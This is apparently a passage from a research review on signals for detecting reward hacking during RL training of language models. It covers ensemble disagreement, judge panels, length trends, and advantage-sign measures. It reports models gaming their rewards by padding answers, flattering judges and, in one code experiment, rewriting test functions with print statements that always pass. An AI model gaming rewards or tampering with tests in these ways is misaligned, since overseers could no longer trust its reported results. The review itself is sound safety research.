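Disagreement among reward models grows during training. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled responses from policies every 2,000 steps of PPO and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the two models came from different pretraining runs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with five proxy reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. As PPO maximised the average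 of the five scores, the variance among them almost tripled.

Neither group tested disagreement as an alarm by setting a threshold and measuring the lead time, and results from Coste and colleagues suggest two problems with such an alarm. When they mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters, the variance started much higher than with clean labels and then rose about 2.5 times. An alarm with an absolute threshold taken from the clean-label run could therefore go off at the first step of the noisy one. The second problem is that penalising disagreement in the training reward weakens the alarm. With this penalty, variance in the noisy case rose by only about 20%. The penalty reduced over-optimisation, but PPO without a KL penalty still over-optimised to some extent.

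Raw scores can also mislead because, for a reward model trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all scores for a given prompt doesn't change the training loss. Two models might therefore differ by several points on every response and still rank the responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term that keeps scores near zero. Without some such correction, the same variance threshold would mean different things for different ensembles.

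The most serious limitation is that an ensemble can agree and be wrong. Suppose that model m gives a response the score

rₘ = r* + s + eₘ

where r* is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share and eₘ is an error of its own. The variance among the models depends only on the eₘ terms. Averaging the scores reduces those terms but leaves s as it was, and taking the lowest score doesn't remove s either. Training against an ensemble discourages hacks that fool one model and leaves the policy free to look for hacks that fool all of them, which are exactly the ones disagreement can't detect.

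Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user but got a positive score from every reward model in the ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and the assistant's layouts became formulaic. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds, but the five models still shared an architecture and learned from the same preferences.

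*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate reward models with three output layers on one shared network, and reports about the same gold reward after PPO. This saves compute and is useful if the aim is a better training reward, but it may make the ensemble a worse warning signal because outputs from a shared network probably have more errors in common.

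### Rubric rewards and a panel of judges

Recent work uses stronger LLM judges as the second estimate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong training judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses on the same criteria, and these scores were used only for evaluation.

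Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of both runs, so it never gave a reason to stop training. The panel's score levelled off much earlier. On HealthBench, which served as an outside check, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge continued to improve.

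The panel is a better judge but still an imperfect one. Against pass and fail marks from medical experts, its unanimous verdicts score 80.5 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, while the weak judge scores 76.3. The two training judges also made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as passing a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. The panel quite possibly makes some of these mistakes too, and the exploitation rate would miss them because it counts only what the panel rejects.

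Panel verdicts are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample responses, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without the rubric. The self-internalisation gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

Δ = mean[log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

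Its expected value is at most zero, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would answer with the rubric. The panel rated the rubric-guided responses well throughout the weak-judge runs, so those responses served as a stable target.

In all four runs, Δ and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, the two peaks coincided for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models (at steps 250 and 200), and Δ peaked 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion one. This is promising across policy sizes, though each configuration was run only once. But nobody can recognise a peak until later measurements are lower, so when the peaks coincide, Δ shows the turning point shortly after it has passed. Stopping at the peak of Δ would still have been slightly better than training to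 the end. It would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while training to the end lost between 0.45% and 1.81% across the three sizes.

More seriously, an alarm based on the gap would not have gone off in the medical run with the strong judge, because the training score and the panel's score rose together. The same three panel models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

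The same models made both judgements, so in this case the shared error lay in the rubric. A panel that applies the training rubric can reveal a judge that misapplies it, but not badly chosen criteria. The judgement made without the rubric has its own slant, because its instructions list conciseness as a separate dimension and tell the judges to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with mistakes. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, improved over the same training run. Whether this policy was over-optimised depends on which of these measures is closer to what the designer wanted.

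### When the gap gives notice

The gap is most useful as a warning when an exploit spreads slowly and quality declines gradually. In the medical run with the weak judge, for example, the panel already rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the first check, while HealthBench scores continued to improve until step 200. A team with access to the panel could have learned early that its judge was unreliable and replaced it before quality fell.

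A fast exploit leaves no such period. In CHERRL's HealthBench lexical run, the share of top-scoring responses with the shortcut rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. If a team measured quality every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel, the share could be below 20% at one check and above 60% at the next. The gap between reward and quality would then only confirm that the exploit had already spread. That is still useful if the team has saved earlier versions of the policy, because it can go back to one and lose only the computing time.

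The gap carries over well as a pattern, appearing with PPO and best-of-n against reward models and with GRPO against LLM judges. None of these studies applied a threshold from one setup unchanged in another, but their figures suggest what would happen. An alarm set at an exploitation rate of 60% would have sounded only after a 21-point rise in the medical run with the weak judge, but at the first check in the science run. Change relative to the start of the run may carry over better. Ensemble variance started at very different levels with clean and noisy labels but grew by similar factors, almost 3 and about 2.5. That comparison comes from a single experimental design, and Coste and colleagues did not report how much the variance grows in runs where quality never falls, which would determine the false-alarm rate.

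## Experiments on response length

Response length is the easiest candidate signal to measure, since it needs no second judge or reward model. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues describe exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. An alarm based on length can have high recall and few false alarms only if responses grow when the policy hacks and stay about the same length when it doesn't. Experiments have found exceptions to both conditions.

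### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings, each with its own reward model. WebGPT contains questions that need long answers, with preferences from human raters. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with preferences based on users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad responses.

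To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, the researchers sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards within each bin. A gain within a bin must come almost entirely from something other than length. The rest of the overall gain comes from the shift towards longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
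| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Average tokens after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Those shares are less certain for WebGPT and Stack, because few bins held many responses from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were about 85%, 44% and 81%. Stack probably has the lowest share because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training.

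The last two rows of the table come from runs without a reward model. The reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156, 250 and 120 in the three settings. These runs did about as well as ordinary PPO. The judges were language models imitating human annotators. They may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

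Length therefore grew in all three settings, while quality improved as far as these judges could measure it. Much of the growth was still unnecessary. In one WebGPT run, where the rewards were rescaled using a running average and standard deviation, responses averaged only 128 tokens, and the judges rated them about as highly as the 230-token ones.

The growth in length also depended on the reward model. For Stack, the researchers trained a reward model on a subset of the data in which longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. Removing the length bias therefore removed the growth, which supports using length as a warning signal.

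The training data for another Stack reward model included extra pairs that ranked an answer to the question above an answer to a different question. The resulting policy beat the ordinary PPO policy in 58% of comparisons, but its responses averaged 256 tokens, only one fewer, so length could not have been used to distinguish the two runs.

A team can check a reward model for length bias before training by measuring the correlation between its scores and length among responses to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack, and the share of reward gain due to length ranked the three settings in the same order. This suggests that the correlation could show where a length alarm would be useful, though with only three settings the match could be a coincidence. Balancing the data does not reliably fix the bias. On RLCD it lowered the correlation only to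 0.62, and on WebGPT the resulting reward model was barely better than chance.

### Length under ReMax and DPO

*ODIN* (2024) tests whether a correction to the reward model works with more than one RL algorithm. On held-out pairs from human-rated conversations, an ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 86.8% of the time when people preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to correlate with length and the other not to, and uses only the second for RL. With this design, the two accuracies were 82.4% and 45.4%, and overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

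The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with ReMax. ReMax has no value function and uses as its baseline the reward for the response the policy gives when it always picks the most likely token. Under both algorithms, GPT-4 rated the ODIN-trained policies higher than others of the same average length, except when responses were very short. Eight students who compared policies of similar length also preferred ODIN's, more strongly at greater lengths.

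The same correction helped under both algorithms, so the reward model is probably a major cause of the padding. But policies with the same average length differed in quality, so a length threshold would not have distinguished the good ones from the bad. *ODIN* uses length to measure hacking, so it can't show how well length tracks hacking. In its experiments, a stronger KL penalty kept responses shorter but lowered their ratings, while training on samples from older versions of the policy tended to make responses longer.

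*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports similar growth in response length under DPO. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, and the averages were 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarisation data. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from these small differences to write responses about twice as long as those in the data.

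A DPO policy also defines an implicit reward, which depends on how much more likely a response has become since training began. This reward had little or no relation to length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. A team that checked for length bias only on the preference data would have missed it, so the check should use responses from the policy.

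Park and colleagues also followed one dialogue run. Within the first 10% of the first pass through the data, responses grew to almost twice the starting model's length and the win rate peaked. Length and KL divergence then kept rising, but the win rate did not improve. An alarm set at double the starting length would have gone off at about the right time to stop. But the win rate was based on judgments by GPT-4, which is known to favour long answers, so true quality may have peaked earlier.

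A second run penalised length. Its responses grew little at first, and its win rate improved steadily. It finished with a higher win rate than the standard run, at almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Length therefore differed between the run that stalled and the run that improved, although the penalty itself limited length in the second run.

KL and length also gave different readings. Among policies with similar average lengths, those that combined a length penalty with a looser KL constraint had moved further from the starting model and had clearly higher win rates. An alarm based on KL would have ranked these better policies as more suspicious. The experiments in *ODIN* and those by Park and colleagues used 2023-era models, but the pattern was not limited to one training method. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another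 change to DPO shortened responses by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### When the algorithm lengthens responses

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that GRPO can lengthen responses even when the reward takes no account of length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. The update penalises each token by 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but by only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to get longer.

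The effect reverses for correct answers. With an advantage of +1, each token of the 100-token answer gets a push of 0.01 and each token of the 1,000-token answer gets 0.001, which favours short answers. Training therefore favours long answers more when the policy fails often than when it usually succeeds, so the same length threshold could behave differently on hard and easy problems.

PPO's published objective does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. One was TRL, which Singhal and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the growth in response length in their runs. Responses became shorter in their length-balanced Stack run, which used the same library, suggesting that the reward model mattered more there.

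To test the argument, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems with standard GRPO and with a variant called Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In both runs, response length at first rose with reward. Under standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while under Dr. GRPO this growth largely stopped. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than standard GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

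An alarm triggered by rising length and levelling reward would have gone off in the standard GRPO run. But the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, which left little to hack, so this looks like a false alarm caused by the algorithm. A length threshold set in one code library may therefore not suit another, even if both nominally implement the same method. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends in performance, which is consistent with the division affecting length more than accuracy.

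Longer responses can also reflect real improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by applying RL directly to a base model, became better at reasoning as its responses grew longer, and several groups have reproduced the pattern. Liu and colleagues think the division by length accounts for part of this growth. They also found that self-reflection is more common in R1-Zero's responses than in the base model's, but that it does not necessarily make them more accurate. Still, length and reward rose together even under Dr. GRPO, so an alarm based on length alone would probably flag healthy reasoning runs.

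Reasoning models also hack rewards through length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) gave longer responses a bonus, whether or not they were correct, to encourage more thorough reasoning, and the models learned to exploit it. A plot of response length alone would not show whether a model was reasoning more thoroughly or collecting the bonus.

### Hacks that add few words or remove them

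Some hacks add only a few words, so response length may not reveal them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores. The policy kept apologising until training collapsed. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), nearly all responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began with "Unfortunately". Many of these responses were truthful, so the opening seems to have earned reward regardless of content. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bias towards self-praise in their judge, and self-praise can also fit into a sentence. Ten extra words make a 200-word answer 5% longer, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

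Other hacks shorten the output. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to explain whether a post broke the rules and then give a verdict. The reward depended only on the verdict, and the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, with some becoming meaningless.

Something similar happened in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where a model had to reason about which of two research ideas would succeed. Late in training, its responses suddenly became much longer and its reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens, just enough for a correctly formatted answer, and the reward recovered. The jump in length came before the behaviour that the researchers call reward hacking, but the reward was already falling steeply, so the problem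 would have been noticeable without tracking length.

Whether either case counts as hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only the verdict, skipping the explanation saves time. An alarm that also responded to falling length would flag healthy runs in which the policy learns to be concise.

Penalising length can remove the warning signal without ending the hacking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies exploited a small LLM judge with very long replies, needless questions and word-for-word repetition. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other hacks appeared. A penalty makes more sense when length is the whole exploit, as in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model naming the emotions in a video listed many near-synonyms because extra guesses could raise its score and synonyms were not penalised. But once length is part of the reward,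 a steady length curve is weak evidence that the policy isn't hacking.

### Abstention in legal reasoning

In the legal experiment in *Better Call Reward*, responses grew longer even as fewer of them contained a properly formatted answer. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. On 320 yes-or-no questions, average length rose from 107 to 193 words, while the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9% and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

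The growth in response length may have caused the abstention. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the generation limit was 256 tokens, which is less than 308 words. During training, responses grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to an average of 250 over the second half of the run. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, so the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether this happened or the model learned to prefer not answering, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two. Of the roughly 35 responses that contained an answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 responses are too few to show that the model's legal ability survived.

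The same study comes closest to testing length as a detector. Its Confidence Theater Score is supposed to combine citations, jargon and length into a number between 0 and 1, but length determines almost all of the score because of how the formula scales the three. Sahoo and Shenk measured the score on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints.

| Training step | Confidence Theater Score | Accuracy |
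|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.890 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.916 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.937 | 33.3% |

The score rises as accuracy falls, but this does not show that it rises early enough to serve as a warning. It also had little room to rise, since it averaged 0.84 before training and ended at 0.98. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that the score fails as a diagnostic because it shares its features with the proxy. Token count would have risen more clearly, but only until responses reached the generation limit. After that, it would have stayed flat however much worse the policy became.

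### What a length threshold would catch

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that give a false-alarm rate or a lead time for response length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. These signs are falling entropy (the policy's choice of tokens becoming less varied), a shrinking spread of rewards, and spikes in KL divergence and update size. The 30-to-100-step range is practitioners' advice, not a measured lead time. It also refers to a visible break in the reward curve, which is a different event from hacking because the reward may keep rising during hacking.

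The published lengths allow a rough comparison. An alarm that goes off when responses become 50% longer than the starting model's would flag ordinary PPO on WebGPT (130% growth) and RLCD (59%), as well as the legal run (80%). It would miss the content-moderation run, and it would also miss PPO on Stack, where responses grew by only 27% although length accounted for almost half of the reward gain. Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch the Stack run, but it would also flag the Stack policy with 256-token responses, which the judges preferred.

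## Experiments on advantages

Response length describes a policy's current behaviour, while the sign of a sampled response's advantage determines whether the next update makes that response more or less likely. If a reward model overrates a bad response enough to give it a positive advantage, the update moves the policy towards that response before the policy's typical output has visibly changed.

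An advantage-based signal can't warn of the first hack, since the policy has to produce a response before it gets an advantage. It might warn of the spread. If 1% of responses are hacks, hacking reaches 50% after about 48 updates when each update multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1, and after about 11 when each multiplies them by 1.5.

One scoring mistake can also give several advantages the wrong sign. For example, if four responses have true rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the reward model gives the first one a 9, the average score rises from 2.5 to 4.5. The worst response then gets a positive advantage and the two best get negative ones. Counting wrong signs requires the true reward, so a usable early-warning signal has to estimate from the proxy reward alone which signs are likely to be wrong.

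### A robustness measure for the sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that wrong advantage signs often cause reward hacking. To find unreliable signs, they calculate how much the reward model's parameters would have to change before a sign flipped. If θ stands for the parameters and Aⱼ(θ) for the advantage of response j, the certified sign-preservation radius is

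Δⱼ = the largest τ for which Aⱼ(θ′) keeps the sign of Aⱼ(θ) whenever ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ τ

A response with a small radius has a sign that a slightly different reward model might have reversed.

Calculating the radius over all parameters takes a separate gradient for every response, which needed too much memory even for fairly small reward models. Ono and colleagues therefore change only the last layer. They assume that the reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called features, and that a linear head converts these into the score w·h + b. Many reward models have this design. The advantages come from Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The radius then follows in four steps:

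1. Subtracting the average cancels b, so the advantage is w·(hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector.
2. Changing w by δ changes the advantage by δ·(hⱼ − h̄).
3. If δ has length ε, the advantage changes by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖.
4. The sign can flip once this equals |Aⱼ|, so Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

The radius is small if a response scores close to the group average or has unusual features. It doesn't account for errors in the other layers, so it tends to overstate how robust a sign is. It still ranked responses fairly well by robustness. With random noise added to the whole reward model, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same.

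The training method SignCert-PO multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where Δⱼ is the response's radius. This halves the advantage of a response with a radius of 2ε and reverses the sign for any response with a radius below ε. It sets ε separately in each batch so that a chosen share q of responses has a radius below ε.

### The eight-action bandit

Ono and colleagues first show the idea in a bandit, a toy problem in which the policy only chooses among eight actions. Each action has six features. The true and proxy reward models both give the first three features a weight of 1, but the proxy gives the last three a weight of 0.4, while the true reward gives them −0.1. Actions 1 to 3 are good and actions 4 to 6 are bad under both models. Actions 7 and 8 use only the last three features, so they have the highest proxy advantages but negative true advantages.

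Under Dr. GRPO, the policy settled on actions 7 and 8, and the true reward collapsed. A single penalty shared by all actions helped somewhat. SignCert-PO produced the highest true reward because actions 7 and 8 had small radii.

The design of the bandit favours this result. If we ignore the group average, the radius of an action with one active feature is the size of the proxy's weight on that feature, which is 0.4 for a hack and 1 for an honest action. If the proxy had given the disputed features a weight of 2, actions 7 and 8 would still have been hacks, but their radii would have been larger than the honest actions'. The radius can detect errors that combine a small weight with large features, but it misses errors to which the reward model gives a large weight, much as an ensemble misses errors that all its members share.

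### Results with language models

The language-model experiments follow the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Each proxy reward model was the same size as its policy. Dr. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller summarising policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the two larger ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response. "Best alternative" is the highest result among three other methods for limiting over-optimisation, one of which uses a reward-model ensemble.

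| Task and policy | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Best alternative | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

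SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, with by far the largest gain for the smallest model. An independent judge, Gemma 3, gave lower win rates for that model but ranked the methods in the same order.

Most of this gain did not depend on the features. A variant that weighted responses only by the size of their advantage reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, achieving 85% of the improvement over Dr. GRPO. Most of the lowest-weighted responses scored close to the group average. In the bandit, however, the hacks had the highest scores. The language-model results are therefore good evidence for distrusting near-average scores, but weaker evidence that the radius can find high-scoring hacks.

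The share of advantages with the wrong sign, judged by the gold model, grew over the Dr. GRPO run with Pythia 1B and stayed lower with SignCert-PO. This fits the theory but doesn't establish that sign errors give early warning. Ono and colleagues plot sign errors against training steps and gold reward against KL divergence, and don't report which changed first. They also don't report whether the radii shrank before quality fell. They checked throughout training that the radius predicted which signs would survive random changes to the reward model, but they compared it with the gold model's signs only for the starting policy.

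An alarm that warned early enough would be useful. The Dr. GRPO policy reached a win rate of 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, so stopping at the right moment would have recovered most of the 39 points that SignCert-PO gained.

### The best setting for one reward model fails for another

Ono and colleagues tested several values of the share q, which works like a threshold, on summarisation. They also varied the amount of preference data used to train the proxy reward model, measured in passes of one labelled pair per prompt. These are some of the win rates, in per cent.

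| Policy and preference data | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO, q = 0.1 | SignCert-PO, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 1 pass | 21.0 | 20.3 | 60.0 |
| Pythia 1B, 10 passes | 55.3 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Pythia 1B, 20 passes | 64.1 | 53.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1 pass | 66.9 | 66.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 20 passes | 95.3 | 96.1 | 96.9 |

With Pythia 1B, setting q to 0.4 nearly triples the win rate when the proxy is trained for one pass over the preference data. After 20 passes, when the proxy had probably overfitted, the same setting lowers the win rate by a third. With Qwen2.5 1.5B and one pass, it does worse than plain Dr. GRPO. The researchers chose q using the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without the true reward couldn't do. Most of the results with more than one pass come from single runs, but the differences for Pythia are large.

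A fixed share can't serve as an alarm anyway, because the same proportion of responses falls below ε in healthy and hacking runs. An alarm would need a fixed radius, but radii aren't comparable between reward models. For example, doubling all of a reward model's features and halving the weights in its head halves every radius without changing any reward.

### Penalising shortcuts in code training

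In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) adjust advantages using a measurement of the policy's hidden states. They used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

Hacking followed the same course in five runs of each model. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many responses, but the code still failed checks in the new tests. The models then mostly attempted honest solutions. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed, and this hack became dominant. A team tracking attempted hacks would have seen them at the first step and could easily have mistaken their later decline for recovery.

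Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama did. When they limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner in both models.

In GRPO, a hack's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. In a group of 16, a single successful hack among 15 failures that compile has an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the other responses solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only 0.88. The hack is the same in both groups, so a threshold on its advantage would respond to the problem's difficulty as well as to hacking.

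To penalise hacks, Wu and Tang gave each response a shortcut score. It measures how far the hidden states point in a direction that separates sentences about gaming a metric from sentences about doing the job properly. The penalty applies whenever a response scores above its group's average. The more successful version multiplies the reward by

1 − α · sigmoid(z)

where z is the response's distance above the average, in standard deviations with a minimum of 0.1 for the divisor. The advantages come from the adjusted rewards. (Wu and Tang write that they read the score at the prompt's last token, but all responses to a prompt share that hidden state. The score would then be equal across the group and trigger nothing, so they presumably read it from the response.)

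With α = 2, every penalised response loses at least its whole reward, because the sigmoid of a positive number exceeds 0.5. A hack with z = 1 goes from 3.5 to −1.6. With α = 1 it would keep 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. A smaller positive advantage still reinforces the hack, but a negative one discourages it. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0% with α = 1 and 24.9% with α = 2.

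Without a penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems. The penalty reduced the hack rate from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama, from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. When Phi-4-mini could not rewrite the tests, it solved 12.0% of the problems after training with the penalty and 1.2% after training without it. A model that never had write access solved 15.2%. Penalising responses that an LLM judge flagged as hacks worked nearly as well, with hack rates of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama.

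The same coefficient worked for four models, which is encouraging for a method that reduces hacking but doesn't show that its trigger would carry over as a detector. The trigger fires in every kind of run, because some responses exceed the group average even when the whole group is honest. The average shortcut score would be a more natural warning signal, since it rose with the hack rate and stayed flat in runs without write access. Wu and Tang describe it as tracking hacking but don't report a lead time.

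### How normalisation inflates small differences

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any information about how far apart the rewards were.

| Rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |

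The GRPO advantages are the same although the gaps in the second group are 100 times as large. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the advantages. Code libraries usually add a tiny number to the divisor, which makes the rule approximate. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that, in agent training, cutting the weight of an extra reward tenfold left the normalised values at about ±7 in groups where every attempt had failed, and training still collapsed.

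*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflation causes reward hacking in image generation. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to several images made from the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores turns trivial differences, including the reward model's own biases, into full-sized advantages, which the paper calls illusory advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports part of this argument by proving that noise in the GRPO update for a prompt can grow as the spread of its rewards shrinks.

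Wang, Li and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against different reward models. Training with HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, and training with UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. Pref-GRPO has a model compare the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate as its reward. On a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, it scored 69.5, compared with 63.6 for UnifiedReward, 58.8 for HPSv2 and 61.3 before training. Three image-quality scorers not used in training rated the HPSv2 images above those from the starting model, so they would not have revealed the problem.

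Pairwise comparison helped, but the results don't show that it did so by removing the inflation. If the comparisons rank the four images in the table in the order of their scores, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO normalises these too, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. In that case, any benefit must come from more reliable rankings. The comparison model also differed from the scoring models, which could account for some of the improvement. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests the effect of the inflation more directly, on text. Removing the division improved performance when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

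Inflation is a problem for a detector whether or not it causes hacking. The squares of the GRPO advantages average exactly 1 in every group with unequal rewards. A plot of their average across groups during training therefore shows only how many groups had unequal rewards, not how badly the policy behaves.

### Moving a threshold between algorithms

An alarm triggered by advantages above 1 would go off for both groups in the table under GRPO, but only for the second under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, another version of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, so an alarm that counted such groups among those used for updates would read zero throughout a DAPO run.

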